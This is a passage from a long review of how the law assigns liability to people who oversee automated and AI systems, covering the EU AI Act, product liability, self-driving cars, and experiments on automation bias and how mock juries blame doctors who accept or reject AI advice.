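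Hospitals can also be negligent themselves. They have a duty to check the competence of the doctors they admit, and a patient could argue that they have a similar duty to check the software they buy. US courts have not settled this. In *Parker v St. Vincent Hospital*, which concerned faulty jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court recognised that a hospital might have a duty to investigate a product's safety but declined to define it without more evidence about the costs and benefits.

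An employee whose employer is vicariously liable remains personally liable for his or her own negligence, although claimants prefer to pursue an employer or insurer that can pay. The employer may even be able to recover the compensation from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked with him. The employer's insurers compensated the father and then sued the son in the employer's name, and the House of Lords allowed the claim. British insurers later agreed not to use this right except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct.

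In practice, employers' policies protect many employees better than the formal rules do. The English health service covers its staff for clinical negligence at work. In the United States, Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that governments paid about 99.98 percent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against police officers. These examples suggest that an employed overseer has little to lose from lawsuits, though lawsuits are not the only risk. A doctor in private practice has no employer to cover the loss and depends on insurance.

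A nursing board or medical regulator can discipline a professional directly by restricting, suspending or cancelling their licence, and an employer cannot bear that penalty for them. Regulators assess whether a person is fit to practise, so they can act even when no patient was harmed. A nurse can therefore face a hearing for an override that turned out well if she exceeded her authority, or for approving alerts for years without reading them.

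### Judges and officials

Judges have the strongest protection. In *Stump v Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without a hearing and without telling the girl, who believed that surgeons were removing her appendix. The US Supreme Court held that the daughter could not sue him for damages. A judge loses this immunity only by acting outside the judicial role or in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. A bail judge who overrides a risk score therefore faces almost no liability, whatever the defendant does after release. Immunity from lawsuits does not reduce the reputational risk to judges' careers that Albright's model includes.

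Other American officials have *qualified immunity* from claims that they violated someone's constitutional rights. Under *Harlow v Fitzgerald* (1982), they are liable only if they violated clearly established law that a reasonable person would have known. An official who followed a published policy can often argue that any reasonable colleague would have thought it lawful. An official who departed from the policy has to justify the decision without that argument, so the immunity can give some legal protection to officials who obey.

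When someone sues a US federal employee for ordinary negligence at work, the law makes the government the defendant instead. Germany's constitution similarly makes the state liable for its officials' breaches of duty and allows it to recover the money from them only for intent or gross negligence. A German caseworker who honestly misjudges an override therefore has little personal liability, but one who ignores an obvious warning could have to reimburse the state.

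### Obeying an order from a superior

In civil cases, an order is not a general defence. An employee who commits a negligent act is liable for it even if the employer ordered it. However, the order affects what a reasonable person would have done.

*Norton v Argonaut Insurance Company*, a 1962 Louisiana case, shows that following an order can be negligent. A doctor ordered 3 cc of a heart drug for a three-month-old baby but did not specify the oral liquid. A nurse who did not know the drug came in an oral form injected it, which made the dose far stronger, and the baby died. She had thought the dose was large and asked other doctors on the ward about it, but she did not call the doctor who wrote the order. The court found both the nurse and the doctor negligent.

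In *Wilsher*, an inexperienced doctor put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave misleading oxygen readings. He asked a senior colleague to check, but the senior missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that the junior had done enough by consulting his superior and that the senior had been negligent. A subordinate who has doubts is therefore in a better legal position after raising them with someone who has the authority and knowledge to resolve them. A person overseeing software can do this only if the institution has given them someone to ask.

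Criminal law is stricter. English law has no general defence of superior orders, so a civil servant who destroys evidence on a manager's instructions commits an offence. The order may still help to prove that the civil servant lacked a guilty state of mind, for example because he honestly believed the files were duplicates.

Military rules are the most exact about when obedience is an excuse. Under the Nuremberg tribunal's charter, having followed an order could only reduce the punishment. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, allows a full defence to a war crime if the person had a legal obligation to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. It treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. American courts-martial ask whether a person of ordinary sense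 and understanding would have known that the order was illegal. Like Raz's exception for clear mistakes, these tests require disobedience only where the error is evident without a full review of the reasons for the order.

Most mistaken directives are not manifestly unlawful. A caseworker who thinks an eligibility rule treats a family unfairly usually has no legal duty to disobey it and often has no legal right to. Some occupations have special rules. For example, pilots may depart from flight rules in an emergency.

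### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that these include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

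The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must enable overseers to interpret the system's output correctly, override it, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and bring the system to a safe halt. The text on the European Commission's site also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

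Deployers have their own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." A hospital that names a nurse as overseer but punishes every override has arguably failed to give her authority. The nurse cannot assume a court will agree, because the Act does not define authority or support.

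Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of the bias. Only the provider has an express duty concerning automation bias, but the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment, which also contribute to it. Reading the two articles together, they conclude that deployers plausibly have a duty to make overseers aware of the bias as far as they control its causes. This interpretation is reasonable, though Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

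Either duty would be hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and it is rarely clear from a single wrong decision that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine the instructions that overseers received or time stamps showing how long they spent on each decision. The same records could count against the overseer. For example, a log showing that a caseworker approved a refusal after four seconds proves that she did not check it, but not that her department gave her too many cases.

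Sometimes it is also unclear whether the overseer made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75 percent of the men's. An overseer who notices this has a reason to intervene, but the provider's threshold does not determine what is lawful. She has to apply EU discrimination law, which relies more on context than on a fixed percentage.

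The Act contains no rule on the overseer's own liability, whether for missing an error or for overriding the system in good faith. Fines for breaching these duties fall on providers and deployers. A doctor who runs a private practice can be both a deployer and an overseer, because the definition of a deployer includes individuals who use a system under their own authority in professional work. National rules on negligence, employment and professional discipline determine the liability of overseers who are not deployers. A US bill, the Right to Override Act, addresses protection for people who override in good faith.

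National courts might use Articles 14 and 26 as evidence of what reasonable care requires. That would help an overseer whose employer had breached its duty to train them, but it could hurt an overseer who had been trained on automation bias and would find it harder to plead ignorance of it.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those that decide on benefits or rank job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces a consolidated text of 27 July 2026, has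 the same wording of the deployer's duty to appoint competent overseers.

### Claims against the maker of the system

An overseer is less exposed to liability if the injured person can recover damages from the manufacturer. Under *product liability*, the maker of a defective product can be liable without proof of carelessness. American courts have mostly hesitated to apply this rule to health software, reasoning that the software only gives advice and a clinician makes the decision. The clinician's power to override the software thus helps the developer avoid liability, even if the clinician had no realistic chance of finding the fault.

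Federal law can also block claims under state law. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred such claims over the safety of a device that had passed the strictest form of federal review. By 2024 only three AI devices had passed that review. Almost all the others had entered the market through a quicker procedure that does not block most state-law claims.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that enter the market after that date. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely. A third party's mistake that contributed to the damage does not reduce the maker's liability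 to the victim. If a defective program recommends an overdose and a nurse fails to notice, the patient can claim in full from the maker, although national law may let the maker seek a contribution from the nurse or the hospital.

The directive covers death, personal injury, and damage to property or data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It will therefore rarely help someone whose caseworker wrongly stopped their benefits because software recommended it.

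A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI. In certain cases, courts would have presumed a link between the defendant's fault and the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did so. The withdrawal had a limited effect on overseers, because the proposal's recitals excluded harm from a human decision in which AI had merely supplied information or advice, on the grounds that such harm could be traced to a person in the usual way. Most overseers in hospitals and public offices make decisions of this kind.

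Medical Economics notes that contracts between hospitals and vendors can also shift liability, long before a case reaches court. Some vendors accept liability, as Digital Diagnostics does for injuries arising from its system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Others require the hospital to cover their losses. Nurses usually have no part in negotiating these contracts and may never see them.

### The user-in-charge of a self-driving car

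The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 removes the duty to oversee a vehicle while its self-driving feature is on, provided the government has authorised the vehicle as able to drive itself. During that time, the person in a position to take control, called the *user-in-charge*, does not commit an offence through the way the vehicle drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, regulators can take action against the company responsible for the system.

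The immunity does not cover matters such as insurance and children's seat belts, which remain the responsibility of the user-in-charge. The car may also issue a *transition demand*, a request to take over within a set time, and the immunity ends when that time runs out. Civil compensation falls under a separate Act of 2018, under which the insurer pays the victim of an accident that an automated vehicle caused while driving itself, and can then claim from whoever was responsible. In 2025 the government said it intended to bring the 2024 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

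This arrangement avoids asking people to watch a reliable machine for hours and then blaming them for inattention. A user does not breach the Act by reading a book while the car drives, provided he can respond to a transition demand. The AI Act, by contrast, requires overseers to watch the system and gives them no immunity.

The British rule still favours leaving the system alone. A user who grabs the wheel because he thinks the car has missed a cyclist becomes the driver and is responsible for what follows. If he is wrong and swerves into another car, a court would judge him by the ordinary standard of a competent and careful driver, taking the emergency into account. Parliament could have extended the immunity to reasonable interventions, but then nobody might have been liable when a driver intervened badly.

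### Green and Crootof, Kaminski and Price on oversight rules

Lawmakers could respond to these problems by dropping the requirement for human oversight or by defining it better. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is the best-known case against relying on human oversight. Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which he thinks the evidence contradicts. He argues that these policies make faulty systems look safe and let agency leaders and vendors shift accountability to front-line staff, who did not choose the system and often cannot correct it.

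Green gives the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a theft suspect. The police chief attributed the arrest to poor detective work. This was partly true, because officers were supposed to investigate a match before acting on it. But blaming the detectives let the department avoid the question of whether it should have been using the software. The city later settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000, so the shift Green describes was more in who was blamed than in who paid.

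Green would place the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for a given decision and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. If experiments showed that detectives rarely notice false matches, Detroit could not rely on detectives as its safeguard.

Crootof and colleagues agree that lawmakers often add a person to a system carelessly, but they see more reasons for having one. The person may be there to correct errors, take over in a breakdown, explain a decision, show respect to those it affects, slow the process down, keep a job, or be accountable. They regard that last role as legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Someone without these is a "liability sponge", a term from Elish and Tim Hwang that is close in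 meaning to "moral crumple zone".

They therefore want lawmakers to state the person's role, because each role requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions must understand them but need not be able to change them. If lawmakers don't want to choose the role, they can make designers declare it. They can reward a well-supported declaration with lighter scrutiny and penalise a refusal with fines or a presumption of bad faith in court.

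Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which did not require users of a system to train their overseers or give them organisational authority. They warned that the draft's emphasis on the overseer's abilities might set that person up for blame. Article 26 of the final Act added duties to provide training, authority and support, but it did not specify the overseer's role. The Act's aim of reducing risks to safety and fundamental rights covers several roles.

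Applying their method to facial recognition means first deciding what the officer should do. If the officer's job is to prevent false arrests, the officer needs training, time and the authority to reject a match, and the rules must also cover the software and the department. This would have improved on Detroit's arrangements, but it would also have made the detectives easier to blame, because under a clear duty to catch false matches, missing one looks like a breach. Blaming them would be fair only if people can do the task under working conditions, so the evidence Green demands should come before the job description.

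The Social Science Research Council reports that US bills with human-in-the-loop provisions have continued into 2026, and that Washington has passed a law that has physicians review an algorithm's output. Those physicians' ability to correct errors will depend heavily on their caseload. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

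## Laboratory experiments on overseers

Green wants agencies to show that overseers can catch a system's errors before relying on them to do it. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have used simulators to test whether people catch such errors. They decide when the system will fail, so they can count the failures people miss. They have also tested whether people check more carefully when they expect to have to explain their decisions.

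### How a reliable system produces complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding result, from two experiments that tested 40 people on a flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), from the same research group, describes what appears to be the first of these experiments in more detail.

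In that experiment, 24 adults did two tasks by hand while overseeing software that did a third. They kept a target centred with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps. The software monitored four gauges and corrected any fault. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the manual tasks, but warned them that the software was not fully reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

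Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In one group, the software caught 14 of them in every block for half the participants and 9 in every block for the other half. In a second group, it alternated between catching 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

The group with changing reliability soon caught more than 80 percent of the faults that the software missed, while the group with constant reliability kept missing most of them. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, gives the averages as 82 and 33 percent. Both groups had detected faults well when they did the gauge task by hand. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

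The effect depended on divided attention. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose only task was to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability changed.

How much the rarity of failures matters is less clear. In the 1992 report, people whose software missed seven faults per ten-minute block did no better than people whose software missed two. This surprised the researchers, who attributed complacency to the software's consistency. But even two failures per block is far more than a pilot or nurse would normally see. Robert Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where each 30-minute session contained only one failure. Fewer people noticed it when it came in the last ten minutes than when it came in the first ten.

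The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency" because it suggests laziness. He argued that a missed failure shows poor monitoring only if the person looked less often than they should have, given their other tasks. In the 1992 experiment, each fault lasted ten seconds, so a person who always recognised a fault would catch one in three by glancing at the gauges every 30 seconds, and five in six by glancing every 12 seconds. These figures are close to the two groups' averages, so the difference between "complacent" and "vigilant" participants could have been as small as a few extra glances a minute. A participant who had been told to concentrate on steering could reasonably think that two glances a minute were enough. An investigator who knows only that an overseer missed a fault can't distinguish neglect from a sensible division of attention.

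Parasuraman and Manzey's own explanation also relies on attention. A system that works consistently gives people a reason to look at it less, especially if they already tend to trust machines. When other tasks compete for their attention, they shift it to those tasks. This does no harm while the system is right, and every uneventful hour makes checking seem less necessary. When the system fails, they have not seen the information that would have revealed the failure. Some people look at the right instrument but don't take in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove them.

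Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid, and exposed some of them to the aid's failures during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others did, though the training did not eliminate complacency. An employer could similarly plant occasional errors in a training version of its software.

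### Following a wrong instruction

The participants in the gauge experiments had to notice something that the software had missed. Researchers call a failure to do so an *omission error*. Many overseers also face cases in which the system's instructions are wrong, and following them is a *commission error*. Both count as automation bias.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced each event and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always accurate.

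On six events the aid gave no announcement. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, whereas students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. On another six events the aid made a wrong recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed it every time.

Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this, because the students underestimated its reliability. They estimated it at about 81 percent, when it was 94 percent, and followed the aid anyway, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

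The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not. But the students with the aid were worse at catching the system's errors, which is the task that justifies having a human overseer.

Adding a second overseer may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that crews made omission and commission errors just as often. Training about automation bias reduced only commission errors. It is easier to remember to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing. The training result limits what employers can expect from the AI Act's approach of making overseers aware of the bias.

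### Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

Recent trials have examined similar questions among professionals who use language models, which can support a wrong answer with a fluent explanation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of the doctors in both groups consulted the suggestions.

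Doctors who received error-free suggestions scored about 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 73 percent for those who received the flawed ones. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the gap between these averages. The errors lowered doctors' scores even though they had taken the course and did not have to use the tool. But a tool that is badly wrong about half of its patients is much worse than any a hospital would knowingly buy, so the trial is weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur in practice.

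In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used errors that their system, CORA, made by itself. CORA searches dermatology texts and attaches citations to its answers. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. For each question they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

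The doctors sometimes followed CORA's bad advice and sometimes rejected its good advice. In 48 decisions, a doctor started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, and the doctor abandoned the right answer in 17 of them. In 171 decisions, a doctor started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, and the doctor rejected the advice in 61 of them. The doctors wrongly rejected advice far more often than they wrongly followed it, mainly because CORA was usually right when the two disagreed. The rates were almost the same, at 36 percent for rejecting good advice and 35 percent for abandoning a correct answer. A hospital that urged these doctors to override more often would prevent some errors and cause others.

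When CORA was wrong, doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of its sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good or bad citations at random. Doctors who already found an answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources. Still, a doctor who checks the citations and confirms only that a related text exists can feel that she has verified the answer, and she could truthfully tell a hearing that she had checked.

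Wrong advice does less total harm when it is rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers concluded that in 12 of them a pathologist had lost accuracy by adopting its error. Those 12 were a tenth of the AI's errors but only 0.2 percent of all observations. The total harm was small mostly because the AI was accurate, and the pathologists could have become less vigilant without changing that total much.

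### Whether accountability makes people check

Employers could try to reduce these errors by making overseers explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), with students in a flight simulation like the one in the NASA report. They told different groups of students that they would later have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, the speed of their responses, or how well they kept the aircraft on target. Other students did not have to justify anything.

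Accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced both omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed or staying on target did not. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had earlier reported less bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The simplest explanation is that people pay attention to whatever they expect to be asked about. For example, measuring how quickly a nurse clears alerts makes her accountable for speed but gives her no reason to check whether the alerts are right.

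The same approach had no significant effect on professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots in a cockpit simulation that they would have to account for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after the main comparison had failed, and it does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots already answer to airlines and regulators throughout their careers, so the prospect of one more interview may not have made them feel much more accountable.

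Some of these pilots later remembered warning signs that would normally accompany the problem but had not appeared in the simulation. This weakens the case for relying on explanations given after the event. An overseer may sincerely tell an inquiry that several instruments confirmed an alert when none did.

Telling people that they are responsible may do even less. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants used an AI dashboard to choose among job applicants. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, the 93 participants had to open more detailed pages to verify what the dashboard showed. The researchers gave some participants only general information, told others that the system could make errors, and told others that they were responsible for the decision. Those told about errors checked the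 applicants' details more thoroughly. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, those told about their responsibility did not.

The results may differ from the student experiment's because the hiring participants were told they were responsible but had no forum, in Bovens's sense, that would ask them for an explanation. An overseer who signs an acceptance of responsibility that the employer files and never discusses is in a similar position. The hiring experiment suggests that such a form would not by itself lead people to check more, although signing a form may affect people differently from reading a notice.

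Only a few experiments have tested accountability with automation. Adam Wilkins found just two when he reviewed the research for his master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019). He added a small experiment in which 40 people played a game that involved sharing resources with an automated partner. He told half of them to expect an interview and the other half that he was not collecting data. The two groups differed in how they shared resources and in the player's and the partner's individual scores, but their combined scores did not differ significantly. People who expected an interview did not feel better prepared to justify their decisions.

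As Wilkins notes, a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience believes. If they do know, they can save effort by choosing whatever the audience will accept. Overseers usually know what their audience believes. For example, a caseworker whose managers bought a fraud-detection system for several million pounds can guess that following the system will need less explanation than overriding it.

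In these experiments, accountable participants had to answer for what they did whether or not they followed the system. None tested a rule like the one in Kentucky's bail courts, where judges had to give reasons for departing from the recommendation, so the experiments cannot show whether such a rule increases automation bias.

### Choosing from six actions or from one

A software designer can prevent many bad decisions by removing the options that lead to them. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects an overseer's sense of responsibility in *Don't blame me*. They recruited 280 people online and kept 274 after checking the data. Each person watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant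 had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one remaining actions. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, because the researchers wanted everyone to experience at least one. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash. They gave similar ratings for the system and its developer.

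People with one action felt less responsible than people in every other group. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood it less well. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in how people judged the system, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

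The group with one action also decided faster and more accurately, but its accuracy is not evidence of good judgement. It mainly reflects the accuracy of the simulated AI, which the researchers had made perfect. In the nine scored rounds the only available action was correct, so participants could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. If a real system were wrong one time in fifty, the same screen would lead the overseer to approve the error.

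Felt responsibility, accuracy and speed did not differ significantly between the groups choosing from two, four and six actions. Surprisingly, cutting the choice from six actions to two did not improve accuracy. The AI removed the least suitable actions first, so it may mostly have removed ones that people would not have chosen anyway. Faas and colleagues infer that designers can remove ineffective options without reducing felt responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains. That is plausible, but they chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they may have missed smaller differences between these groups.

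In this experiment, restricting people's options improved performance only when it left them no choice to make. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether the law should require a human overseer where a safe design gives that person no useful role in the decision.

Participants with only one selectable action could still reject it, so everyone formally had a choice. But rejecting it did not save the drone, which made rejection a pseudo-option in Sterz and colleagues' sense. Participants in all groups rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Many real systems offer the same two buttons, and whether they give the overseer a choice depends on what happens after a rejection. A nurse who declines a recommended dose can observe the patient, call a doctor or give a smaller dose. A clerk who declines a benefits decision may find that the software returns the same decision the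 next morning.

Like the dependent users van den Hoven described, an overseer who sees only the recommended action has no grounds for rejecting it, so the overseer's approval makes the decision no more reliable than the system alone.

The final round makes the responsibility ratings harder to interpret. No available action could have prevented the crash in that round, so people with six actions had no more control over it than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. If they were thinking of that round, their ratings reflected how much choice they seemed to have, and a designer could make overseers feel responsible by adding buttons that do not help. Faas and colleagues warn against doing this.

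Another explanation is that participants were also thinking of earlier rounds. Those with several actions had often crashed the drone through their own mistakes, so they would have had good reason to feel more responsible than those with one action, who had rarely done so before the tenth round. The questionnaire referred to "the crash of the drone" and participants completed it only once, at the end, so their answers cannot separate the two explanations.

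The participants were also online volunteers who presumably had little experience of flying drones, and they faced no consequences when one crashed. A professional who had to face an injured pedestrian's family might feel responsible even with only one button available, or might insist more strongly that the software had left no choice. The ratings also record only how people felt about themselves, and an employer or a court might blame the person who pressed the only available button without learning that the other five were greyed out.

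## Mock-jury and survey experiments on blame

Mock-jury and survey experiments use short written cases, called *vignettes*. Researchers vary one or two details and randomly assign participants to a version, so any difference between the groups' answers is probably due to the change. Most of this research concerns malpractice. Participants fairly consistently judge professionals harshly for rejecting advice that turns out to be right, but the results conflict on whether following wrong advice protects professionals from blame.

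### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how the public judges doctors who accept or reject AI advice. In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a doctor who consulted a system called Oncology-AI about the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating suggests less liability. The researchers analysed 1,356 answers after excluding people who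 failed comprehension checks.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
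|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In the 2020 results, the rating was 1.22 points higher when the doctor gave the dose the AI recommended, and 0.68 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose. Each effect held regardless of the other, so the two add together. Agreement with the AI therefore mattered nearly twice as much as agreement with ordinary practice, although legal doctrine relies mainly on ordinary practice.

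A doctor who rejected the nonstandard advice and gave the usual dose got no extra protection. Her average rating was 4.55, slightly below the 5.09 for a doctor who accepted the same advice. She would probably do better in a real lawsuit than these ratings suggest, because a judge could end the case before it reached a jury if she had plainly met the standard of care.

Because the patient always came to harm, the experiment compares the mistake of accepting bad advice with the mistake of rejecting good advice. It can't show what people think of a doctor who rejects bad advice, since that doctor's patient does well and has no reason to sue.

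Tobia and colleagues also point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely the treatment is to cause harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jury would find a doctor liable 30 percent of the time if she harmed a patient by accepting standard advice, and 60 percent of the time if she did so by rejecting it. She reasonably believes that the advice has a 20 percent chance of harming this patient and that her own choice has a 5 percent chance. Her risk of liability is then 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 percent, if she accepts the advice, and 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 percent, if she rejects it. She is legally safer overriding the advice, even though a jury would judge a failed override more harshly.

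Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, and the four ratings are in the same order, but the effect was smaller. Accepting standard advice was rated 1.90 points higher than rejecting it in 2020, and 0.71 points higher in 2023. By then many people had used chatbots that make mistakes, which might explain the change, but the experiment did not test this.

The German physicians' judgments matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople and rated acceptance of standard and nonstandard advice about equally. (The paper gives their average for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, an evident misprint for 6.07.) They still judged a doctor who rejected standard advice more harshly. They all came from four academic hospitals and may have had less experience of malpractice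 cases than the experts courts normally choose. German laypeople gave more weight to the standard dose than to agreement with the AI.

### Missed abnormalities and the AI's error rates

Neither dosing experiment included a doctor who had no AI, so they can't show whether having AI makes a doctor better or worse off. Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues added that comparison in an experiment that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. In it, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and whom the patient or family was suing (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Participants said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

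In the brain bleed case, 56.3 percent of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. That rose to 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. When the AI had missed the bleed too, the figure was 50.0 percent, and the difference from the version without AI could easily be chance. The cancer case showed the same pattern. About 79 percent sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, compared with about 64 to 65 percent when the AI had missed it or the story did not mention AI.

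Overriding a correct AI made the radiologist look worse. Unlike the judges in Albright's model, radiologists who agreed with a wrong AI got little or no protection from blame.

Two further groups learned how often the AI made mistakes. The researchers used two measures, which are easy to confuse. The *false discovery rate* is the share of the AI's positive results that are wrong. The *false omission rate* is the share of its negative results that are wrong. Suppose an AI examines 220 patients, 12 of whom have a brain bleed:

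| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| AI clears the scan | 2 | 198 | 200 |

Ten of the 20 flags are false, so the false discovery rate is 50 percent. Two of the 200 cleared patients have a bleed, so the false omission rate is 1 percent. Participants in the experiment received these two rates.

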